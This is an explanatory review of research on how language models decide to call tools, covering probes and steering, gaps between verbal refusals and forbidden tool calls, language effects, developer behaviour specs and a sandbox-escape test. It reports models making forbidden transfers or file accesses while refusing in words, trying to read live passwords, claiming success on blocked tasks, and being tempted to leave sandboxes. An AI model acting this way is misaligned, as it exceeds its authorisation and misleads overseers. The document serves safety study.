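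The same model can overuse tools in one subject and underuse them in another. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made about eleven needless calls for every needed call it missed. On factual questions, it missed 146 calls and made 108 needless ones. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with more missed than needless calls on arithmetic and more needless than missed calls on factual questions. Like the tool overuse rate, a single number for how readily a model calls tools would hide this difference.

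The mismatch rate can also mislead because it counts a missed call the same as a needless one. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice about whether to call the tool on 41.7% of questions. If it had never called the tool, it would have been wrong only on the 14.5% where it needed it. Never calling would have given a lower mismatch rate in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject, mostly because the models could answer most of the questions alone. But a model that never used the calculator would be much worse for anyone with a hard sum.

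### When a needed tool doesn't help

A model may need help and still gain nothing from the tool it is given. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated need from gain by running seven models without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose whether to use. They define the utility of a call as the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, so utility is negative when the tool lowers the score.

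They asked GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without a search, it described the colour and got full marks for factual accuracy, but when given search results it described Coventry City Football Club and scored 0.58. Across 500 questions of this kind, forcing the model to search improved 44% of the answers that had needed help and made 32% of the good ones worse.

A model that often fails without a tool is not necessarily underusing it, because the tool may make its answers worse. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B solved 52% without a calculator and, when free to choose, called the calculator on only 5%. Judged by need, it badly underused the tool. But when Wu and colleagues forced it to use the calculator on every problem, it solved only 28%, so never using the calculator was better than always using it. Llama-3.2-3B, which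 Cheng and colleagues also studied, solved 17% of a set of multiplications alone and none with the calculator. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the calls they counted as missing would have produced right answers.

The two studies also show how much the set-up affects how often a model calls a tool. Llama-3.2-3B called a calculator on 28% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems and on 100% of Wu and colleagues' multiplications. The studies used different problems, prompts and surrounding software.

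Wu and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.5. It got 99% of the multiplications right without help, yet called the calculator on 66% of them. On GSM-Hard, where it got only 72% right without help, it called the calculator on 29% of the problems. More calls there would have fixed few errors, since forcing the model to use the calculator raised its score only to 75%. But the needless calls on multiplication suggest that stronger models' tool use can also track need poorly.

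### What a linear probe reads

When a model makes a needless tool call on an easy question, its internal states may not distinguish that question from a hard one, or the distinction may be present but not affect the call. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with linear probes.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

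P(tool needed) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, if there are only two activations, with h = (3, 1), w = (2, −4) and b = 1, the sum is 3 and the probability is about 95%. Researchers adjust w and b, but not the language model itself, until the predictions fit a set of labelled questions. They then test the probe on questions outside that set.

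Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both probes read the activations near the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The need probe scored above 0.4 across many layers of most of the models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on factual questions. The call probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere.

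The same coefficient can be calculated between a model's tool calls and its need. On arithmetic, it is 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B, so for these models the probe predicts need better than the model's behaviour does.

It also does better than asking the models whether they need a tool. When Cheng and colleagues told the models to say first whether a tool was necessary, the answers scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every factual question. On arithmetic, the models then mostly did what they had said, but this often differed from what they had done without being asked. Asking a model whether it needs a tool therefore changes the behaviour under study. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed its behaviour on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

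#### Two directions at right angles

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction. Cheng and colleagues compared the directions for "needed" and "will call" using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions were partly aligned on arithmetic. In the late layers, they were nearly perpendicular at the last token of the question, from which the model produces the first token of its reply. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosines at the same position in the late layers were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

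Cheng and colleagues take this as the reason that calls don't follow need, but it may mostly restate that finding in geometric terms. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the measured values are roughly what we would expect from unrelated directions. If a model's calls barely follow its need, training probes on the two will tend to produce unrelated directions, whatever the cause.

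#### Where the errors arise

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared the model's measured need for a tool on each question with the need probe's reading, and then compared that reading with whether the model called the tool. For both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most mismatches were between the reading and the call. In these cases the probe's reading was right but the model did the opposite, even when the probe was very confident. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

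They then used the probe's predictions to control tool use, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, and on factual questions from 30.5% to 19.9%. These lower figures are the probe's own error rates, since the model no longer chose whether to make a call. They confirm that the need probe works on questions outside its training set, though less well on factual ones.

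However, the comparison favours the probe. Cheng and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples labelled with the model's true need, while the model's calls had no such training. A probe trained this way will usually predict need better than the model's calls do, and the method counts every such difference as a failure to act on knowledge.

### Giving the signal back to the model

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger test and tried to use the signal. They built tasks in 18 settings at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20, and a hard one might be to multiply two twelve-digit numbers or give the founding date of an invented treaty. Six Qwen3 and Llama models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, tried the tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues counted a tool as needed if the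 model failed on a single attempt, whereas Cheng and colleagues used ten attempts.

The models called tools freely when they were available. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced its calls, but often cut useful ones too. Qwen3-4B's calls fell from 2,118 to 484, and its accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points.

The need probe was much better at telling the tasks apart. Across the six models, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen task that needs a tool a higher score than one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Sun and colleagues then started the model's reply with a short sentence based on the probe's prediction. If the probe predicted no need, they used "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, they used a sentence saying that the question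 called for a tool. The model then continued the reply and was free to ignore the sentence.

On average, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The method worked best on Qwen3-4B, which made 38% fewer calls and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points.

Llama-3.3-70B is the odd case. Its calls fell by about a third and its accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but most of this improvement must have come from starting the reply with a sentence about whether to use a tool, regardless of which sentence it was. Sun and colleagues varied the threshold at which the probe recommends a tool from 0.1 to 0.9, so that many tasks received the opposite sentence. The model's total calls moved only from 2,976 to 2,804, and its accuracy hardly changed.

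### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether the model needs a tool. The title of their paper says that models "already know" when to call tools, but the prediction doesn't establish this, because the activations also carry information about the question's length and the size of its numbers. If hard sums have more digits, the classifier could predict need by detecting digits, and so could one that simply counted the digits in the question's text.

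Sun and colleagues partly tested this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, with no information about which tasks the model had failed. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B reached 84.8% accuracy with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Information about the particular model helped, but difficulty alone accounted for most of the result. They say they have not ruled out surface cues.

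Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, directly compared probes on model activations with classifiers that read only the text. Both predicted whether a request calls for outside information, whether it calls for processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. These labels describe the request, not what any particular model can do. Probes on four models got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, against 83% to 86% for the text classifiers. On requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer, the probes fell to 58% to 62% and the text classifiers to 36% to 39%. Activations therefore hold more information than the obvious cues in the wording, but much less than the first scores suggest.

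The signal also weakens on questions closer to everyday use. Sun and colleagues trained probes on each of six public question-answering sets, and these scored between 0.64 and 0.84. Wu and colleagues drew questions from real ChatGPT conversations, and need probes on six open models scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on them, not far above chance. It is harder to tell from a question whether a model knows an obscure fact than whether it can multiply two long numbers.

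A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so even a perfect probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, a method called steering. Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the "will call" direction and corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, which shows that this direction influences tool calls.

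The researchers did not try pushing the activations towards "needed", because they argue that no output shows what a model internally takes its need to be, and they describe that result as correlational. The experiment would still have been informative. If the push made calls more frequent, that would be some reason to think the model's choice draws on the signal, and if it had no effect, the signal would look like a by-product of reading the question. Until someone runs that test, the researchers' term "knowing" means only that their probe can read the signal from the activations.

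### The decision to call and the reasons given for it

The evidence is stronger for the tool call itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they act. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the push was for or against a call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

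In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Normally the model wrote that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it called the tool with the volume at 100 and wrote in its reasoning that the user might have wanted this. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that reasoning often justified a decision they had imposed. So when a booking model writes that it needs to ring the restaurant, the same tendency may produce both the sentence and the call.

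A model's decision can't always be predicted from its internal state before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model trained to reason about whether to intervene, which is a related choice but not a tool call. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 that a classifier got from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. With reasoning turned off, it reached 0.997 from the start. Written reasoning can evidently shape the decision in some models, and whether it does in a given agent's model needs to be tested.

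Asking a model to reason first does not reliably improve its control over its tool calls. When Sun and colleagues told models to consider first whether they needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It kept writing that it would use a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Some kinds of training don't help either. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples, with direct answers where it had succeeded without a tool and tool calls where it had failed, and it made slightly more calls afterward. Zeng and colleagues' explicit penalty for each call was far more effective.

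If control means calling a tool when it helps and not calling it otherwise, the pairs of call rates are better evidence than the probes. By that measure, the small models have some control in most cases, but Llama-3.2-3B has none on arithmetic. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5.5, because its activations are not public. Its needless calculator calls for multiplication could therefore come from a signal it doesn't use, the lack of such a signal, or a learned habit of calling a calculator whenever one is available.

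Probes may be more useful for helping people control a model than for showing how much control the model itself has. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, propose reading an agent's activations before each action, so that software can hold a risky call for review or flag a tool the agent seems about to skip. Developers who rent a model over the internet can't do this because they don't have access to its activations. It also matters what the probe was trained to predict. If a booking can only be changed by phone, changing it still requires a call after the user has written "don't ring them after all", so a probe that predicts whether a tool is needed would be the wrong safeguard against that call.

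## Experiments on whether a refusal in words carries over to tool calls

A model's words and its tool calls are separate outputs, so it can refuse a request in words and still act on it. This mismatch is called a text-action gap. It can occur within a single run, as when a booking model says it won't phone the restaurant but phones it anyway. It can also occur between two settings, as when a model refuses a request in an ordinary chat but acts on it when it has tools.

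An experimenter can find a gap within a run by comparing what the model wrote with the record of its calls. Finding a gap between settings requires giving the model the same request with and without tools while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do well.

### A bank transfer above the limit

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around that limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each handled 250 transfer requests in three conditions: as a chatbot without tools, as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and as an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocked.

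With tools, the share of runs in which a model made or attempted a forbidden transfer depended heavily on how the request was worded:

| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Called the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needed some arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Cited someone's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Described an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, so anyone who had tested it only in chat would have badly misjudged what it would do at the bank. Yu and colleagues also conclude that access to tools caused the violations, but their design can't establish this because it compares what the models wrote without tools with what they did when they had them. A chatbot without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so its violation rate is zero whatever the model would otherwise have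 done.

The evidence for Mistral is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports "perfect compliance" in chat for both models, but according to the results section, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the chats that needed arithmetic, 18% of those about emergencies and 2% of those that cited authority. For emergencies, its rate with tools was also 18%, so there is no sign that the tool made a difference there.

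An example in the paper raises another doubt. A user asks for a transfer of $2,000 and calls it an internal correction. In the condition where forbidden transfers went through, the model sent two payments of $1,000. In the condition with blocking, it tried to send the full $2,000 at once. The first call should have been the same in both conditions, because they should have differed only in what happened after a call, and Yu and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the models' output. Either the inputs differed, or the output was less repeatable than the researchers assumed.

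Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs that needed arithmetic but completed one in only 41%, which they take as a sign that blocking hides much of the risk. But 41 is exactly half of 82, and both figures seem to be shares of the same 100 runs, half of which had blocking. If so, every attempt that wasn't blocked succeeded, and the difference reflects only how many runs the researchers assigned to each condition.

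### Words and calls in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had six models act as assistants at organisations such as a wealth manager, a school and a law firm, with tools that could access confidential records. Most requests were for something the assistant should not do, made either outright or with familiar kinds of pressure or trickery. Across 17,420 runs, they used fixed rules to check whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call, and a pattern-matching program to check whether its final message was a refusal. They counted a run towards the gap if the model attempted a forbidden call and ended with a refusal that revealed no personal data.

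Each model ran under three system prompts. The neutral one told it to use the available tools to help the user. The second added a reminder to check that an action was authorised and to explain a refusal. The third added an instruction to call the relevant tools first, much like one of the sample instructions that Anthropic offers developers. The table shows the share of runs with a forbidden call and, in brackets, the share that counted towards the gap:

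| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 26% (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% (21%) | 27% (7%) | 84% (28%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% (4%) | 43% (5%) | 76% (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% (4%) | 62% (7%) | 50% (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% (8%) | 36% (6%) | 75% (9%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% (7%) | 40% (4%) | 85% (8%) |

Most runs with a forbidden call did not count towards the gap. A low gap rate does not show that a model is safe, because one that never refuses has no gap. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 266 of its runs ended in a refusal, and 211 of those (79%) contained a forbidden call. For Claude, the same share was 7%.

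#### Calls that came before the refusal

These figures probably overstate how often a model refuses something while doing it. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which comes after all the calls. A model might open a client's file, see that it is confidential and decline to share it, and that run would count as a gap case. Of the 219 gap cases under the safety reminder, 167 contained a single forbidden call. The researchers find a single call hard to explain as exploration, but we would expect one look-up and then a refusal from a model that judged the request only after seeing the file. The look-up would still be a violation, because the model was not allowed to open the file.

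Blocking seems to inflate the count as well. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned the reason to the model. If the model then writes "I cannot access those records", the statement is accurate, but the program may count it as a refusal. The published rates imply about 1,000 gap cases in total, and a separate analysis of the runs without blocking found 511, so the third with blocking appears to have produced about half.

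Reading a model's decision from ordinary prose can also create an apparent gap between what it says and what it does. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and compared the move they stated with the move they made. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26% of cases when a program guessed the stated move from free text, but in only 0.7% when the model had to state its move on a labelled line. Cartagena and Teixeira's program produced results that matched a judge model's on 97% of the messages they checked, so this problem is probably small in their experiment.

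Some of their cases are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its message but put the real data in a tool's inputs. In another run, Claude was managing a company's servers when a user tried to talk it out of its security rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified the manipulation and committed to following the rules. It then argued that the tools had their own access controls, and it tried to read four live passwords and keys. The software blocked those calls. Only a third of the runs had such blocking, and a model that relies on software to stop it is safe only where people have set those limits.

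#### How much the system prompt changes

Changing the system prompt shifted the rate of forbidden calls by 21 percentage points for Claude, 57 for GPT-5.2, and amounts in between for the other four models. The models and the users' requests stayed the same, and the added text was only a few sentences that any developer could write. A rate for GPT-5.2 therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it. The neutral prompt gave no explicit safety guidance, so some forbidden calls under it may come from a model following the only instruction it had about tools.

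Claude's low rates come mostly from runs in which it called no tool. Under the neutral prompt, this happened in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% of DeepSeek's. Claude attempted a forbidden call in 76% of the runs in which it made any call, and the other models did so in 85% to 89%. Cartagena and Teixeira take this as evidence that Claude avoids tools and doesn't judge requests much better than the others. But making no call is the right response to a forbidden request, and looking only at runs with a call selects the ones where a model is most likely to have gone wrong. Claude's call rate on permitted requests would help to settle this. Cartagena and Teixeira report that Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with permitted requests, but a model that never called a tool would get the same result.

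Tool avoidance explains DeepSeek's results better. DeepSeek was the only model that made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use; its rate fell from 79% to 50%. But its total calls also fell, from 3.4 to 1.8 per run, and the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the forbidden rate fell only from 86% to 78%. It is unknown why DeepSeek called tools less when the prompt encouraged their use.

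#### What blocking could and could not show

Under the neutral prompt, blocking cut leaks of personal data in the models' replies by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that blocking limits the damage but doesn't make models less likely to attempt the calls.

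The design of this experiment made its result almost inevitable, because a model with blocking read the same text as a model without it until the software stopped its first forbidden call. By then, the run already counted as an attempt.

Knowing what a model does after the software blocks a call would be more useful. Cartagena and Teixeira mention that some models stopped, others kept trying through different tools, and in extreme cases a model reported success on the blocked task, but they don't say how often each happened.

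### From refusals in chat to unsafe calls

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. The researchers wrote each request in three versions: one for an ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure. They then counted how many of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools.

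Qwen3-14B had the widest gap. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289 (52%) and for about 59 of the roughly 95 requests it had not refused in chat (62%). Refusal in chat was therefore a weak predictor of what Qwen would do with tools. It was a better predictor for Llama-3.1-70B, which made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and 48% of those it had not.

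As in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the system prompt made a difference. The table shows the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools, without added pressure:

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
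| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

A safety reminder almost closed the gap for Gemma and cut Llama's by more than two thirds, but it hardly helped Mistral. Qwen still made an unsafe call on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. Command R's figures were low because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Two transcripts show Gemma refusing and making the tool call in the same turn. In one, a user wants a patient's record without submitting an access request. Gemma declines and asks for the patient's ID, but the same turn contains a call for the full record of patient "12345", a number the user never gave. In the other, Gemma offers to demonstrate a search tool and writes that it has only simulated the call, but the log contains a complete call for a privileged legal file. Gemma may have meant this call as an example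 for the user, but the surrounding software would normally run it.

#### Separating the tools from the wording

The versions of each request differed in wording as well as in tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts ask the model to use particular tools by name, such as "use the patient record tool." Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of having the tool. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, half of the requests named a tool and half only described a goal. This made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, by 10 points, which is somewhat reassuring. But all of the models in that experiment had tools, so the comparison can't show what adding tools does.

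Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly. They included a condition that they criticise Yu and colleagues for leaving out, in which the model can see the tools but is told to answer in conversation. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests and added one element at a time: a system prompt that encouraged tool use, then the tools themselves, and finally an order to make the tool call.

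The system prompt alone had little effect on refusals. When the tools were visible, all eight models refused less often, even when instructed to answer in English prose. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat, 55% when the tools were visible and 10% when it was also told to use them. Gemma-4-12B refused 94%, 87% and 78% under the same conditions. After the researchers removed an instruction to make tool calls from the system prompt, making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusals, depending on the model.

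Models therefore refuse less often when they have tools, and less often still when they are also ordered to act. The size of the tool effect is uncertain because the scoring changed between conditions. In chat, a judge model decided whether a reply was a refusal, while in the conditions with tools, a program checked whether the model had called a relevant tool. A model that wrote out harmful advice without calling a tool would have counted as refusing, so the true effect could be larger.

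#### What the internal refusal signal predicts

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless chat requests and treated this direction as a refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

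Restoring the signal to its level in the matching chat did not fix much. It removed 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, mostly because Qwen made no call in those cases, and 89% of the calls Qwen still made were unsafe. It removed between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in Mistral, Command R and Llama, and 90% in Gemma, almost entirely because Gemma made no call.

Strengthening the signal further, until nearly all unsafe calls disappeared, also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests in Mistral and Llama. Strengthening it less worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

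The "refusal signal" may also be misnamed in some models, because Qwen and Gemma refused harmful chat requests more often after Gupta and colleagues removed it. Llama's results need extra caution because it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment but on 45% to 61% in the tests of the signal. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of models with tools, though usually a little less well than in chat. But with tools, the models refused only when the harm signal was considerably stronger than in chat. So a failure to recognise harm is probably not the main problem. The researchers turned off written reasoning where possible, so a model that reasons before it acts might behave differently.

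### Requests in other languages

Safety tests in English can also miss unsafe calls because models may call tools more often when a harmful request is in another language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page, and a tool that could fetch the page. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% of requests in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. The system prompt and the tool's description stayed in English. Every model had a higher average rate in the other languages than in English, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate went from 21% in English to 77% in Igbo.

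Four commercial models fetched the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo, but for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they were not simply calling tools more often in general. When the request contained no address and the same models had to supply one, their average rate of calling the tool was 15% in English and between 24% and 58% in the other languages.

A model that fetches a page can still refuse after reading it. Some calls may also come from models that did not understand the request. The four smallest models could state the goal of 99% of the English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in the four languages with the least text on the web. The larger and commercial models understood much more, so misunderstanding explains less of their increase. Nawal and colleagues translated the requests with language models and could not find native speakers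 to check the translations.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, found that language affected whether models carried out harmful actions. They gave 30 models workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as hiding female candidates from a recruiter. Under a system prompt that told the models to refuse unethical requests, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 1% of them in English and 40% in Hindi. Across all models, rates under that prompt were reliably higher in Hindi and Portuguese than in English, but not in Spanish or Chinese.

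### Attempts to close the gap

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports experiments in which agents firmly committed to following a rule in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents committed every time, the simplest safeguard, asking a model in advance whether it will follow a rule, could not have identified which of these runs would fail.

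Giving the model a proper way to refuse seems to work better. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a set-up that separates safety reasoning from the rest of the task and includes refusal among the actions a model can choose. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to more than 90%. They may have refused none before partly because the original set-up gave them no recognised way to do so. But GPT-4o's harm score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07, and both models still completed at least 93% of harmless tasks.

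Training a model to refuse harmful tool use can make it much worse at using tools. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one kind of safety training for agents cut Qwen3-4B's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%. A model like that would make fewer forbidden calls, but it would also be bad at ordinary tasks such as moving a dinner booking.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

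Yu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested models that date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 70 billion parameters. The six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested in February 2026 were among the leading ones at the time, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Bonás and colleagues' experiment suggests that some newer models handle openly harmful requests far better. Each model went through 6,480 trials, half of them with a neutral system prompt that did not mention ethics. In 16,822 trials, a model made a substantive call to a tool that could do more than read data. In 8.57% of those, a judge model found both a harmful call and a refusal or ethical objection. The exact share is uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with a human on which cases belonged in this group. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was half of 272 trials.

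GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive calls of this kind in any trial. Gemini also used the same tools to complete all 110 harmless tasks the researchers set, so it did not avoid these calls because it was unable or unwilling to use the tools.

The difference between GPT-5.2's 69% and GPT-5.4's zero is not evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different kinds of tests. Cartagena and Teixeira's requests included more trickery, and in most of their settings any call to a tool that opened sensitive records counted as forbidden. Bonás and colleagues left out calls that only read from a database. A newer model that never filters out female candidates might still open a confidential file when a user gives it a plausible reason.

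There is also evidence that tools slightly weaken refusals in strong models, at least in their written answers. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. With tools, the share of questions that a model failed to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was in the answers rather than in the tool calls, since zooming in on a picture is not forbidden.

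Takehi and colleagues found that, on requests a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and became more common with each further call. A zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged led to about as many failures as a working one. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced the failures, which suggests that the original request loses influence as tool results accumulate. If so, a short test with one call would understate how often an agent fails when it makes dozens of calls before replying.

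None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the available evidence on models of that generation comes from the developers' own safety tests.

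## Developers' rules for acting with tools, and their tests of whether models follow them

OpenAI and Anthropic each train their models to follow a long published document on how the models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, which the company released in its long form in January 2026. Like instructions in a prompt, the rules in these documents can't block a tool call, so they work only if the model follows them.

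### What the two companies ask for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can cause harm. First, the agent may pursue the wrong goal because it misunderstood the task or because a third party misled it, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. To prevent this, OpenAI tells the model to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask questions where appropriate. Second, the agent may understand the task but carry it out badly. OpenAI's advice for this case includes limiting side effects and "staying within bounds".

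Users rarely spell out everything an agent needs to know. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects the model to fill in the gaps "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". When instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user conflict, a ranking called the Chain of Command determines which applies. For work that needs a lot of independence, the Model Spec also calls for a scope that the user and the model both understand, including the sub-goals the model may pursue, the costs it may run up and the points at which it must stop for approval. Suppose the restaurant will move Friday's table to eight only for a non-refundable $40 deposit. The user never agreed to that, so a model that follows these rules would ask before paying.

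Anthropic relies more on a comparison with a conscientious professional. In its constitution, it asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to stop for every small question during a long task, because waiting takes time. It prefers Claude to carry on, making choices that people can easily see and undo. The exception is just before a destructive step, when asking a person is usually most worth the delay.

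In the deposit case, both documents would have the model ask the user the same question. They differ more on contacting outsiders unasked. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not adopt. Anthropic accepts that, once other options have run out, reporting severe misconduct to an outside body without permission could in principle be right. In practice it tells Claude to rule out such reports for now, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The two rules currently require much the same conduct, but they would diverge if models' judgement improved, because Anthropic's objection rests partly on Claude's poor judgement and OpenAI's does not.

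### A sandbox with a way out

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what Claude does when the sandbox has a weakness it could use to get out. Siren gives the model a routine system administration task and places something useful, such as a file or a login credential, outside the sandbox. The weaknesses are easy to find, so the test measures whether a model uses a way out more than whether it can find one.

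The prompts tempt the model to leave its sandbox without giving it permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), they may call for a thorough search or stress the job's urgency, and AI judges rejected any prompt that was unrealistic or authorised leaving. The set-up sits inside a second sandbox to prevent real harm. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards its products add.

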